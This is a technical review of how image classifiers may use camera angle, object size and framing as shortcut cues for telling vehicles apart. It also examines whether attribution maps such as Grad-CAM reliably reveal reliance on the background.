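The average score falls by 48% for classifiers and 38% for detectors (the paper prints 48% for both, which doesn't match its averages). The fall is largest for Caltech-101, which has side views, and smallest for PASCAL, which has unusual angles. The detector trained on Caltech-101 scored 11.0 on PASCAL, while the one trained on PASCAL scored 54.2 on Caltech-101. We would expect this if training on varied angles prepares a detector for side views, but training on side views doesn't prepare it for varied angles.

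But Caltech-101 differs from PASCAL in other ways, such as tending to show a single object in the middle of the frame. Even if the angle caused the whole fall, the result would be evidence of sensitivity to angle, not necessarily of a shortcut. The task was to separate cars from everything else, so the side view would be a shortcut only if it was much rarer in the pictures without cars.

Testing on another dataset can also miss an angle shortcut. Torralba and Efros call people's habit of photographing objects in similar ways "capture bias", and note that it might be much the same in every dataset. If people everywhere photograph buses from the front, a classifier that relies on the front view will do well on all their pictures.

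Fixed cameras can create a stronger link between angle and vehicle class than photographers do. *Attribute Descent* (2022) describes VeRi, a set of traffic-camera pictures in which one camera films only the fronts and rears of cars and another films mainly the sides. If the camera that films fronts stood over a bus lane, the angle would predict "bus" very well. Angle can also be strongly linked to car model. In the training pictures that *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data* (2013) examines, only 16 cars face right. For several models, including the Ford Ka and the Fiat Panda, at most one angle had both training and test pictures.

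### Vehicles in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on far stranger angles. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, each belonging to an ImageNet class. They used a graphics program to draw the objects on a plain background, so the classifier couldn't use scenery to identify them.

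In ordinary views, with each object upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees, the network was right 83.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each object random rotations around all three axes and a random position and distance, and drew it three million times. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of the pictures. The figure was 3.48% for the school bus, 1.27% for the trailer truck, 0.83% for the minibus and 0.29% for the jeep.

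Few street cameras would record most of these poses. The vehicles are often upside down or standing on end, and many are far away. The correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so the 3% partly reflects object size. The 83.2% is a better guide to the effect of moving a camera round an upright vehicle, and it suggests that most viewing directions cause little trouble. That figure is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose the 30 objects from about 100 partly because the network recognised them easily.

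Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses the network classified correctly and changed one thing at a time. Turning the object to a random direction, as on a turntable, caused an error 69% of the time, and tipping it forwards or backwards caused one 83% of the time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees, and the smallest tip about 8. But the starting poses came from the random set, in which correct answers are rare, so most were probably close to a pose that failed. It may take a larger change to cause an error when a bus starts upright in an ordinary view.

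The wrong labels covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Errors made with at least 70% confidence still covered 797, and the median object had 240 different wrong labels. When the researchers tested real photographs of objects at odd angles, the network labelled one tow truck a lawn mower. The wide scatter of wrong labels suggests that the network didn't recognise the objects. If it were using the angle to tell buses from trucks, it would be more likely to confuse those two.

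Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object in bright, medium and dim light and listed its 50 most frequent labels in each. For the median object, 47% of the labels that appeared on any list appeared on all three. They infer that certain poses are strongly associated with certain classes. The overlap does hint at such a link, but they compared only the lists, not which pose produced which label. An object's colours and parts might instead suggest the same wrong labels in many different poses.

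They also compared failed poses with the roughly 1,300 training pictures of the same class and found no similar pictures for objects such as the school bus and garbage truck. This supports the explanation that the network had never learned what these vehicles look like from such angles.

Adding misclassified poses to the training pictures greatly reduced errors on the objects shown, but much less on new ones. With AlexNet, an older network, errors on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, they fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The retrained network may have learned a new spurious cue. The researchers suspect that it used the plain grey background, which only the added pictures had, to tell them apart from ordinary photographs.

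The failures carried over to the detector YOLOv3. It correctly labelled the school bus and the trailer truck in all 36 ordinary views of each. It was then right on only 4 of 1,350 bus poses and 26 of 1,350 truck poses taken from those that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. Since COCO has classes for both buses and trucks, counting how often the detector mistook one for the other at each angle would have come closer to testing for a shortcut.

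### Training on some angles and testing on others

Drawing vehicles by computer also lets researchers choose which angles a network sees in training. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise the Thunderbird from the side. Their Biased-Cars dataset has 15,000 realistic street pictures of five car models. They divided the quarter turn from front to side into five ranges of 18 degrees, which gives 25 combinations of model and angle.

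Five of the 25 combinations of vehicle model and camera angle were set aside for testing, with each model and each angle appearing once. The networks learned to name both the model and the angle from varying numbers of the other 20 combinations. Each network was trained on 3,400 pictures, so those trained on more combinations had fewer pictures of each. Training on more combinations substantially improved performance on the unseen combinations and slightly lowered it on the familiar ones.

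Adding combinations might improve performance because it brings some training angles closer to those in the test. To rule this out, Madan and colleagues began with the combinations closest to the test angles and then added increasingly distant ones. Performance on the unseen combinations still improved.

The experiment comes fairly close to testing for a shortcut. If each angle appears with only two of the five models in training, knowing the angle raises the chance of guessing the model from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2, but with four models per angle it rises only to 1 in 4. On the unseen combinations, a network that relied on the angle alone would score 0%, because the correct model never appeared at that angle in training, while blind guessing would score 20%.

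More combinations of car model and angle make the angle a weaker cue, so the networks may have improved because they relied on it less. Seeing each car from more sides may also have taught them which features belong to it at every angle. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but counting how often the networks mistook a car for a model they had seen at the test angle could help to do so.

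The main results also combine accuracy for the car model and accuracy for the angle into a single number. Madan and colleagues report that neither accuracy on its own always rises steadily.

They explain the improvement by measuring units inside the network. Some respond to one car model at many angles, and others to one angle whatever the car. For a unit of the kind that responds to a car model, they calculate

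selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance).

Here a is the unit's average activity for its preferred car, the one it responds to most, and b is its average for the other cars. "Highest" and "lowest" are its average activities for the preferred car at the angles where it responds most and least. All activities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.2, and the activity for the preferred car ranges from 0.9 at the front to 0.3 at the side. Selectivity is then 0.5, invariance is 0.4, and specialisation is about 0.45.

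Median specialisation and performance on unseen combinations both rose with the number of combinations seen in training. This fits the idea that the networks had learned features that work at any angle, though it doesn't prove that those features caused the improvement. Separate networks for naming the car and the angle also did much better on unseen combinations than a single network that did both. Madan and colleagues suggest that a network that only names the car can discard information about the angle, which a shared network has to keep.

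They found the same pattern in photographs of toys on a turntable, with six classes that included buses, cars and monster trucks. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing camera angle as a cue for telling buses from cars, but it included no trains, and the performance figures are again consistent with both explanations.

### What each view shows

Some errors happen because the view hides what distinguishes the classes. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification*, introduced CompCars, which has 136,727 web pictures of whole cars. They used part of it to train a separate network for each of five views. They tested the networks on the type of car, such as sedan, SUV or minibus, and the number of doors, using car models that weren't in the training pictures. In another test, the networks had to identify the make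 of car models that were in the training pictures.

| Accuracy | Front | Front and side | Side | Rear and side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of car (12 types) | 54.1% | 57.1% | 62.7% | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Number of doors | 67.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| Make | 71.0% | 68.0% | 50.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% |

The side view is best for identifying the type of car and the number of doors, probably because it shows the roofline and the doors. The front view is best for identifying the make, perhaps because it shows the grille and the badge. The amount of training data doesn't easily explain the side view's lead, since the whole collection has about twice as many pictures that show both the front and the side as pictures that show only the side.

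Each network received images from only one view, so the angle couldn't help it separate the vehicle types. The differences between the networks' results show how much evidence each view contains. A classifier that recognises vehicles better from the side may therefore be making good use of what is visible from that angle.

### From a map to an edit test

An attribution map can reveal an angle cue only indirectly, through the parts it marks. For example, the maps for "bus" might concentrate on the windscreen and grille even in pictures taken from a front corner, where the side windows are just as visible. The classifier then depends on parts that are hidden in a side view, so we can expect it to do badly on side views. If the attribution moves to the side windows and roofline in side views, the classifier has probably learned to recognise the bus from more than one direction.

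Neither pattern shows that the model uses the camera angle itself as a cue. A high "bus" score on a picture of a truck, with the attribution on the truck's windscreen and flat front, would be better evidence that it does.

Yang, Luo and colleagues trained networks on close-ups of single car parts. The networks identified the car model most accurately from the taillight, at 68.4%, against 47.9% from the headlight. The researchers think one reason is that the model's name often appears beside the taillight. Even if an attribution map highlights only a small area around the taillight, the network could therefore be using the lamp, the lettering or the rear view in general.

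An angle shortcut could be confirmed with the edit test in the invented example, where the same truck is drawn from the side and from the front. Changing only the angle would take some care, because turning a long vehicle to face the camera also makes it fill less of the frame. A bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide shows roughly a fifth as much area from the front as from the side at the same distance. Enlarging the front view about 2.2 times in height and width, against a plain backdrop, would correct for this. The shape of the outline would still change, but that is part of changing the angle.

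No published study appears to have isolated camera angle as a shortcut for telling trains, buses and cars apart. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, provide some of what such a study would need. They took pictures from 33 ImageNet classes, including locomotives, and used an image-editing model to give each object 20 different backgrounds. They then made 11 variants of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, two with a different viewpoint and the rest with changes such as size, position or cropping.

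They combine these edits with maps of CLIP's decisions. To make the maps, they group similar patches, hide one group at a time and measure how much the match between picture and label drops. They then sort CLIP's errors by whether the attribution lies mostly on the object or on the background, and count only about 9% of its errors on ImageNet as driven by the background. An error caused by the camera angle would usually fall in the object group, along with confusions between similar classes. The map can therefore help rule out the background, but testing the angle requires the edited viewpoints.

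### The camera as a device

"Camera cue" can also refer to traces left by the device and by later processing, such as the make of camera, the exposure time and the JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies these traces, which don't include the direction the camera points. The closest is focal length, which affects how much of a scene fits in the frame. In a large collection of web pictures, those with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

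The paper is still useful here because it shows how to test whether a network uses a cue that people can't easily see. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then varied the share of training pictures saved with their class's setting. The other pictures got a random setting.

They measured reliance on the JPEG setting by classifying each test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar network features. In one version of the test, training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. The other version reversed this. A network that ignored the setting would do equally well in both. The performance gap between the two versions grew as the link between class and setting in training got stronger.

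Stojnić and colleagues found a similar effect with real camera settings. They collected three sets of 6.4 million web pictures each, which differed in how well the camera and its settings predicted the subject. Networks trained on the set where they predicted it best were the most easily misled by the camera.

The same design could work for camera angle. One could train networks on rendered images in which 50%, 70% or 90% of buses face the camera and 50%, 30% or 10% of trucks do, respectively. If front-facing trucks received higher "bus" scores as the share of front-facing buses rose, that would be strong evidence that the networks had learned the angle as a cue.

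### Newer models and unusual poses

Tests of more recent models still mostly measure sensitivity to angle. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, drew 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and offered two possible names for each. Five vision networks were almost perfect on the upright objects. On the rotated ones, the best network scored 70.1% and people scored 98.9%, while guessing would give 50%.

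Among models that handle both pictures and text, the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude did much worse on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash largely overcame the problem on this test, scoring 97.7%, close to the human result. These models date from 2024, so the weaker scores may not reflect how current models perform.

The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled almost half of the rotated pictures, and the test used its label as the wrong option for those. The best vision network scored 82% on the other rotated pictures, so the choice of pictures explains only part of that network's gap with people. People also got much worse at recognising rotated objects when they saw them for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an object in an unusual pose takes extra mental processing, which suggests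 that a failure to recognise one needn't involve a shortcut.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) also finds that changes of viewpoint can disrupt large pretrained vision models and significantly affect the tasks they are used for. It studies everyday objects and doesn't test whether a model uses the angle as a sign of the class. Good results at every angle wouldn't rule this out, because a model could recognise every clear picture of a bus and still favour "bus" when a distant, blurred vehicle faces the camera.

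Researchers have documented few camera-angle cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations in models that process images and text. About 41 involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and only two involve the position or orientation of objects. Angle shortcuts may be rare, but they are also harder to notice than shortcuts that rely on a second object in the image.

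## Object size and framing as cues

A bus fills more of the picture as the photographer walks towards it, even if the camera angle stays the same. If people usually photograph one kind of vehicle from closer than another, frame fraction (the share of the picture's area that the vehicle covers) will predict the class, and a classifier could learn to rely on it.

### Real size, distance and resolution

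Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, use a standard model of a camera. An object of real width R at distance Z appears

r = f × R ÷ Z

pixels wide, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For most cameras, f is roughly the square root of the number of pixels in the picture. Applying the formula to both width and height, then dividing by the number of pixels, gives

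frame fraction ≈ real width × real height ÷ distance².

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high, seen from the side at 4 metres, covers about 42% of the picture (6.75 ÷ 16). A train 200 metres long and 4 metres high, seen from the side at 165 metres, covers about 3% (800 ÷ 27,225) and crosses the picture as a thin band. The train's side is more than 100 times as large as the car's but takes up a fourteenth as much of the picture.

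Frame fraction doesn't depend on resolution, because the number of pixels cancels out of the formula. COCO's size categories (small, medium and large) are instead based on the pixel area of an object's box. None of the birds in *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) counts as small by that rule, although they look tiny in the full picture.

Resolution can also be a shortcut. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) trained networks to detect cropped photographs. To keep the networks from using the original resolution as a clue, the researchers resized each picture three times to random dimensions before shrinking it to 224 by 149 pixels.

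### A classifier that measures only size

Frame fraction, the share of the picture an object fills, varies a lot between ImageNet classes. Russakovsky and colleagues found that swimming trunks fill 1.5% of the picture on average and spider webs 85.6%, so size alone would separate those two classes well. Vehicle classes probably differ less. The table below gives invented figures for 100 pictures of each of three vehicles.

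| Frame fraction (invented) | Train | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| 10–30% | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| 30–50% | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Over 50% | 5 | 15 | 45 |

The best single threshold in this table for telling trains from cars is 30%. Calling everything below it a train and everything else a car gets 85 trains and 70 cars right, or 77.5% of the pictures. When buses are included, the same rule is right 52% of the time and gets every bus wrong. Using two thresholds, 10% and 50%, and calling everything between them a bus raises the accuracy to 58%, compared with 33% for guessing.

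Suppose the train pictures come from a station platform, where 90 trains out of 100 fill more than 30% of the frame. The rule for trains and cars then gets only 10 trains right. If the cars haven't changed, its accuracy falls to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

Real traffic pictures may contain a weaker size cue. *Bangladeshi Native Vehicle Detection in Wild* (2024) groups vehicles by the pixel height of their bounding boxes. About 32% of cars and 11% of trucks are under 50 pixels high. If there were equal numbers of cars and trucks, labeling every vehicle under 50 pixels a car and every other vehicle a truck would be right 61% of the time. The other height bands are broad, so a finer measurement might do better. Pixel height is also only a rough measure of how much of the frame a vehicle fills.

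A network could easily measure area. ResNet-50 averages each final feature map over the whole picture before computing the class scores. If one map responds to painted metal, a vehicle that covers twice as much of the picture will roughly double that average. Training can then give the average a positive weight for "car" and a negative one for "train". The cue would matter most in dark or blurred pictures, where the vehicle's shape provides less evidence.

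### How cropping changes apparent size

Training usually changes the size of objects before the picture reaches the network. A common procedure cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Testing usually shrinks the whole picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the middle 224 by 224 pixels. Objects therefore tend to appear larger in training than in testing.

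Suppose a bus would be 60 pixels wide if the whole of a square picture were 224 pixels wide. A training crop that covers a quarter of the picture is half as wide, so resizing it makes the bus 120 pixels wide. In the test, the bus is only about 69 pixels wide. In general,

size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × 256 ÷ 224,

where σ is the width of the training crop as a share of the picture's width. It ranges from about 0.28 to 1. Touvron and colleagues calculated that the ratio averages about 0.80, so objects in the test tend to look about a fifth narrower than they did in training.

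They compensated by enlarging the test pictures. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet of a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops.

| Width of test crop, in pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The best of these widths is close to the 280 pixels expected from the size mismatch (224 ÷ 0.80). Larger pictures also change the averages that reach the network's final layer. When the researchers retrained the last layers to allow for this, accuracy rose to 79.0% with 384-pixel test crops, a total gain of two percentage points.

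Larger test pictures also contain more detail, which could account for some of the improvement. But Touvron and colleagues found that when they tested on 224-pixel pictures, training on 160-pixel crops worked better than training on 224-pixel ones. Detail can't explain that result, because the network was trained on less detail and tested on the same amount.

Enlarging the whole test crop doesn't change the fraction of the frame that the bus fills, because the bus and the street grow together. The experiment therefore shows that the model is sensitive to an object's size in pixels, but not that it uses size as a cue. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives an example of this sensitivity in which slightly enlarging an object sharply lowers the score for the correct class.

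Random cropping should weaken a frame-fraction cue, since it shows each vehicle at many sizes. It may not remove the cue, because cropping can enlarge a vehicle but never shrink it. Even the tightest square crop around the distant train would leave it filling only about 10% of the frame, while the nearby car would fill at least 42% of any crop that contained all of it.

### Zoom and position in ImageNet

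In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the framing of a picture limits a classifier. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions per scale, which made 324 versions. They counted a photograph as solved if a network correctly classified at least one version. They also picked out the 36 most useful versions overall.

| ImageNet pictures solved | Standard crop | Any of 36 versions | Any of 324 versions |
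|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |

The figures for 324 versions are partly due to luck, because more attempts give more chances of a correct answer. Luck matters much less with 36 versions, though the researchers chose those versions by checking which ones the networks classified correctly. Both columns are upper limits, because choosing the best zoom for each picture requires knowing the right answer.

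These results don't show why a particular zoom helps. It might cut out a misleading object, move an off-centre vehicle to the middle, or bring the vehicle closer to its usual size in training. As with camera angle, the wrong answers would be more informative. For example, a model might mistake trains for cars more often as the trains get larger in the picture.

Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine positions, allowing the best zoom at each. In ImageNet, the share of pictures solved was only a few percentage points lower at the worst position than at the centre, perhaps because the objects are large enough to reach into most of the crops. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) calculated in *Corner Cases* that objects in ImageNet fill about half the picture on average.

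The gap between the centre and the worst position was about 25 points in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and about 23 in ObjectNet, which varies viewpoints and backgrounds. Enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Better results on these collections could therefore come partly from better framing rather than better recognition of unusual objects.

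Zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet, but not CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues say CLIP does best when some background is visible and does poorly on tightly cropped objects. *QLIP* (2025) reports a related bias in CLIP's image encoder, which recognises features best at a middle scale because it was trained on pictures of one fixed size.

### Cars moved and resized on the road

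A network may ignore size even when size would help it get the right answer. The evidence comes from van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, who tested four networks that estimate distances from a single photograph. The test pictures came from KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car. Two formulas give the distance to a vehicle on a flat road:

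distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the picture

distance = focal length × camera height ÷ distance in the picture from the horizon down to the wheels.

The second formula uses the same geometry as the car-finding method of Hoiem and colleagues. In ordinary pictures, the two formulas agree. Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 metres above the road and a car is 1.5 metres tall. At 10 metres, the car is 105 pixels tall and its wheels are 112 pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres, both numbers halve. If someone edits the 10-metre picture to make the car half as big but leaves its wheels at the same height in the frame, the first formula gives 20 metres and the second still gives 10.

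Van Dijk and de Croon cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into empty spaces in other road scenes, simulating distances up to three times the original. In one set of images, they changed both the size and position of the objects. In another they changed only the position, and in a third only the size, keeping the point where each object touched the road fixed.

When both position and size changed, three of the four networks estimated the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only position changed, the networks could roughly estimate the distance. When only size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed.

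An object's vertical position in the frame is also an imperfect cue to its distance. When the researchers cropped pictures higher or lower to imitate a tilted camera, all four networks underestimated how far the horizon had moved, and their distance estimates shifted.

The experiment concerns distance, so it can't show whether a classifier uses size to tell a bus from a car. It does show that a strong link between size and the right answer doesn't prove that a network uses size, and why researchers need to change size and height in the frame separately. An attribution map that highlighted the car would be consistent with either cue.

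Some later models do use size to judge distance. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the test on DPT, a transformer, and found that size contributed to its estimates, though position still mattered. DPT was also trained on more varied pictures, so its use of size may not come from its design.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 models which of two objects was closer. In computer-drawn scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when size and height in the frame both pointed to the right answer. It was right 50.2% of the time when size was misleading and 42.8% of the time when height was misleading. Height was the stronger cue for eight of the 11 models.

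That ranking matches how useful the cues are in real photographs. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height in the picture, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models often treat objects higher in the picture as farther away.

### Separating size from background

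Researchers can test whether the fraction of the frame a vehicle fills affects the predicted class by editing the vehicle and the background separately, and much of the technique already exists. *ImageNet-E* (2023) edits the size, position, direction and background of objects in ImageNet pictures, and *SI-Score* (2021) pastes 614 cut-out objects onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used the SI-Score pictures and found that networks pretrained on more data were less sensitive to object size.

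Suppose a classifier was trained on pictures in which cars usually filled more of the frame than buses. To test it, someone starts with a sharp photograph of a bus on a street, cuts out the bus, and fills the gap with more street.

1. Paste the bus back so that it covers 15% of the picture, then enlarge it to 45% on the same background. The visible street shrinks from 85% to 55%.
2. Return the bus to 15% and crop the street from the outside until it again covers 55%. Fill the other 30% with a plain border.

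The border in the second step keeps the bus at a fixed size. Without the border, the classifier's software would enlarge the cropped picture to the standard size, and the bus would grow too. The table shows how two classifiers might respond.

| Score for "car" on a picture of a bus (invented) | Classifier that uses size | Classifier that uses the amount of street |
|---|---|---|
| Bus 15%, street 85% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
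| Bus 45%, street 55% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bus 15%, street 55%, border 30% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Enlarging the bus has the same effect on both classifiers, and they respond differently only when the street is cropped. If a classifier scored 0.20 in the last row, cropping the street would account for about 0.10 of the original rise and the size of the bus for the other 0.20. This assumes that the two effects add together and that the border has no effect of its own.

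The border may well have an effect, since padding can become a cue, as it did for aeroplanes. Repeating the test with several border colours would help, and so would resizing the bus against a plain backdrop. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) uses the second method on models that give numerical answers. It hides everything except the object and rescales the object by 1.4 or 0.6. If a model's answer is proportional to the object's width in the picture, the larger version should produce an answer about 2.33 times as high (1.4 ÷ 0.6). If size doesn't matter, the ratio of the two answers should be near 1.

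Resizing the bus or cropping the image could also affect the result in other ways. An enlarged bus hides the street beside it, while cropping removes the edges of the scene, and these areas may contain different cues. Enlarging a small cut-out blurs it, so it is better to start with a large one and shrink it for every version. If the wheels stay in place while the bus triples in area, the scene may look wrong, but moving them down would also change the bus's vertical position in the frame.

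For the classifier that uses size, an attribution map would show that the bus matters, but not that its size does. The map for "car" would highlight the bus at both sizes, and cropping the street would leave the map much the same. We would see the same thing if the classifier mistook the bus's windows for those of a car.

For the other classifier, the street counts as evidence against "car". LRP can show this as negative attribution on the street, and the total should shrink in both edited versions. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which would hide this evidence, so the map could highlight only the bus even though the missing street caused the change.

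### Size in studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the fraction of the frame a vehicle fills as a shortcut for telling trains, buses and cars apart. Recent work on vehicles still concentrates on other cues. For example, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines background shortcuts and angle gaps in radar images.

The closest study using photographs is by Fatima and colleagues, who varied object size and background together, though not specifically for vehicles. They cut out the boxes around ImageNet objects, filled the gaps and pasted the boxes back at three sizes, either on the original background or on one from another picture. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on centred objects, before and after retraining on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background type.

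| Object's box, as a share of the picture | Original network, own background | Original network, random background | Retrained, own background | Retrained, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| 14% | 62.2% | 23.4% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| 25% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

Changing the background lowered the original network's accuracy by 34 percentage points for the smallest objects and 17 for the largest. After retraining, the drops were about 8 and 2 points. Retraining also raised accuracy on the smallest objects against their own backgrounds from 45.8% to 62.3%. The pictures were equally small for both networks, so lack of detail can't explain all of the original network's errors on small objects.

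The experiment shows that background matters more when the object is small. It doesn't show whether the network associates small objects with particular classes.

Detectors can also be less confident about small objects without having learned any link between size and class. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) studies detectors that average the features of all the pixels in a region of a picture and compare the result with a phrase. In the paper's model, the variance of the noise in that average is inversely proportional to the region's area, so it quadruples when the area falls to a quarter. The extra noise tends to lower the match with the right phrase.

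Object size can also bias a classifier through the way it calculates its answer. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues studied classifiers built from image generators in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026). These classifiers add noise to a picture, predict that noise using each candidate caption, and pick the caption with the smallest total error.

Fathi and colleagues showed a diffusion classifier scenes with two to five objects and had it choose between the right caption and one that misnamed a single object. The classifier was correct 95% of the time when the largest object was misnamed, but only 59% of the time when a smaller one was. An OpenCLIP model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77% between the same conditions. Word order also differed between the two conditions, but an analysis of the errors suggested that size was the main cause of the diffusion classifier's drop.

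Heatmaps of the prediction errors helped explain the result. The errors were concentrated on the object that the wrong caption misnamed, as they should be. But a large fork elsewhere in the scene also produced small errors over a wide area, and their sum was enough to affect which caption was chosen.

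## Whether attribution on the background means a faulty model

Suppose an attribution map for "train" highlights the rails. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier is faulty, by an argument like this:

1. The map shows which parts of the picture the classifier used.
2. A classifier that uses the background has learned a shortcut.
3. Attribution on the background is therefore a sign of a faulty classifier.

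Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, say that attribution on the background is usually read as a sign of a faulty model, and that nobody had tested this reading systematically. Both of its premises can be false. The obvious remedy, training the classifier until its maps stay on the object, can also fail.

### Attribution on a black background

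Adhikari and colleagues used ImageNet-9 pictures in which everything except the object was replaced with black. They expected a context share near zero, since a black background contains no scenery to use, but it was above 30%. The share stayed high when noise or a flat average colour replaced the black, and both convolutional networks and transformers showed the effect.

This result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. The researchers kept only pictures in which the context covered more than 30% of the area, so even a map spread evenly over the picture would have a context share above 0.30. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also lets attribution on the edge of an object spill onto the black around it.

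Zero is the wrong baseline for the context share. With Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, the ordinary ResNet-50's context share stayed below 40% on every version of the pictures. If the share is already above 30% with a black background, real scenery adds less than ten percentage points.

The maps also gave some correct information about which network relied more on the background. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 had a context share above 60%. Its accuracy fell by 14.5 points when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the right class, compared with 5.8 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. But the first network's context share was also above 60% on black backgrounds, so scenery can't be the only cause of the high share.

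The context share was about 20% higher on pictures the network misclassified than on those it got right. That makes sense, because the maps explained whichever class the network ranked first. If the network labels a picture of a fish in front of a kennel as "dog", the map for "dog" should highlight the kennel.

A high context share can still be a poor sign of an error. Suppose a network classifies 840 of 1,000 pictures correctly and 160 incorrectly. The context share is high in 40% of the correct cases and 60% of the incorrect ones. Then the network correctly classifies 336 of the 432 pictures with a high context share, or 78%.

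The opposite mismatch also occurs. In one example from Adhikari and colleagues, a ResNet-50's predictions for a picture of a sofa match the scenery ("lakeside", "coast"), but the Grad-CAM map for its top prediction highlights the sofa.

### A strip the network cannot see

The black backgrounds don't show whether the maps were wrong, because the black pixels could still affect the networks' output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network in which the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row picture can't affect the output. They took VGG16, an older convolutional network, and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature maps to the later layers. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% without this change.

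They then made 200 pictures with two animals of the same class, one above the other, so that the lower one was in the unseen strip. A correct map would be blank there. On a scale from 0 (the strip is blank) to 100 (the whole map lies in the strip), Grad-CAM scored about 22. Six related methods scored between 18 and 56, and only HiResCAM scored 0.

The error comes from Grad-CAM giving each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map responds to long straight lines and has a value of 4 on both the side of a carriage and the track below. The later layers use only the value on the carriage, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 on the track. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.5, so its map shows 2 in both places. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, which gives 4 on the carriage and 0 on the track.

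HiResCAM errs in the opposite direction. Its maps were blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% had no effect on the network's output. Each cell of the last feature maps responds to a wide patch of the picture, so pixels below the visible cells can still influence them.

This experiment doesn't explain the attribution on black backgrounds in a ResNet-50. That network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map and a single weight for each map is correct.

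### Suppressor variables

Adhikari and colleagues suggest that attribution methods assign importance to suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical link to the class but improves predictions when the model combines it with another feature.

For example, suppose a classifier has to tell white buses from grey trucks by the brightness of one side panel. That brightness is the sum of the paint (3 for a bus, 1 for a truck) and the daylight, which is 0, 2 or 4 equally often for both vehicles. A panel brightness of 3 could be a bus in poor light or a truck in better light, so the best rule that uses only the panel is right 67% of the time. The brightness of the road shows only the daylight. The rule

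score = panel brightness − road brightness

gives 3 for every bus and 1 for every truck, so it is always right. The road alone is useless, since it is equally bright behind buses and trucks. Yet in a map of gradient magnitudes, the road gets as much attribution as the panel.

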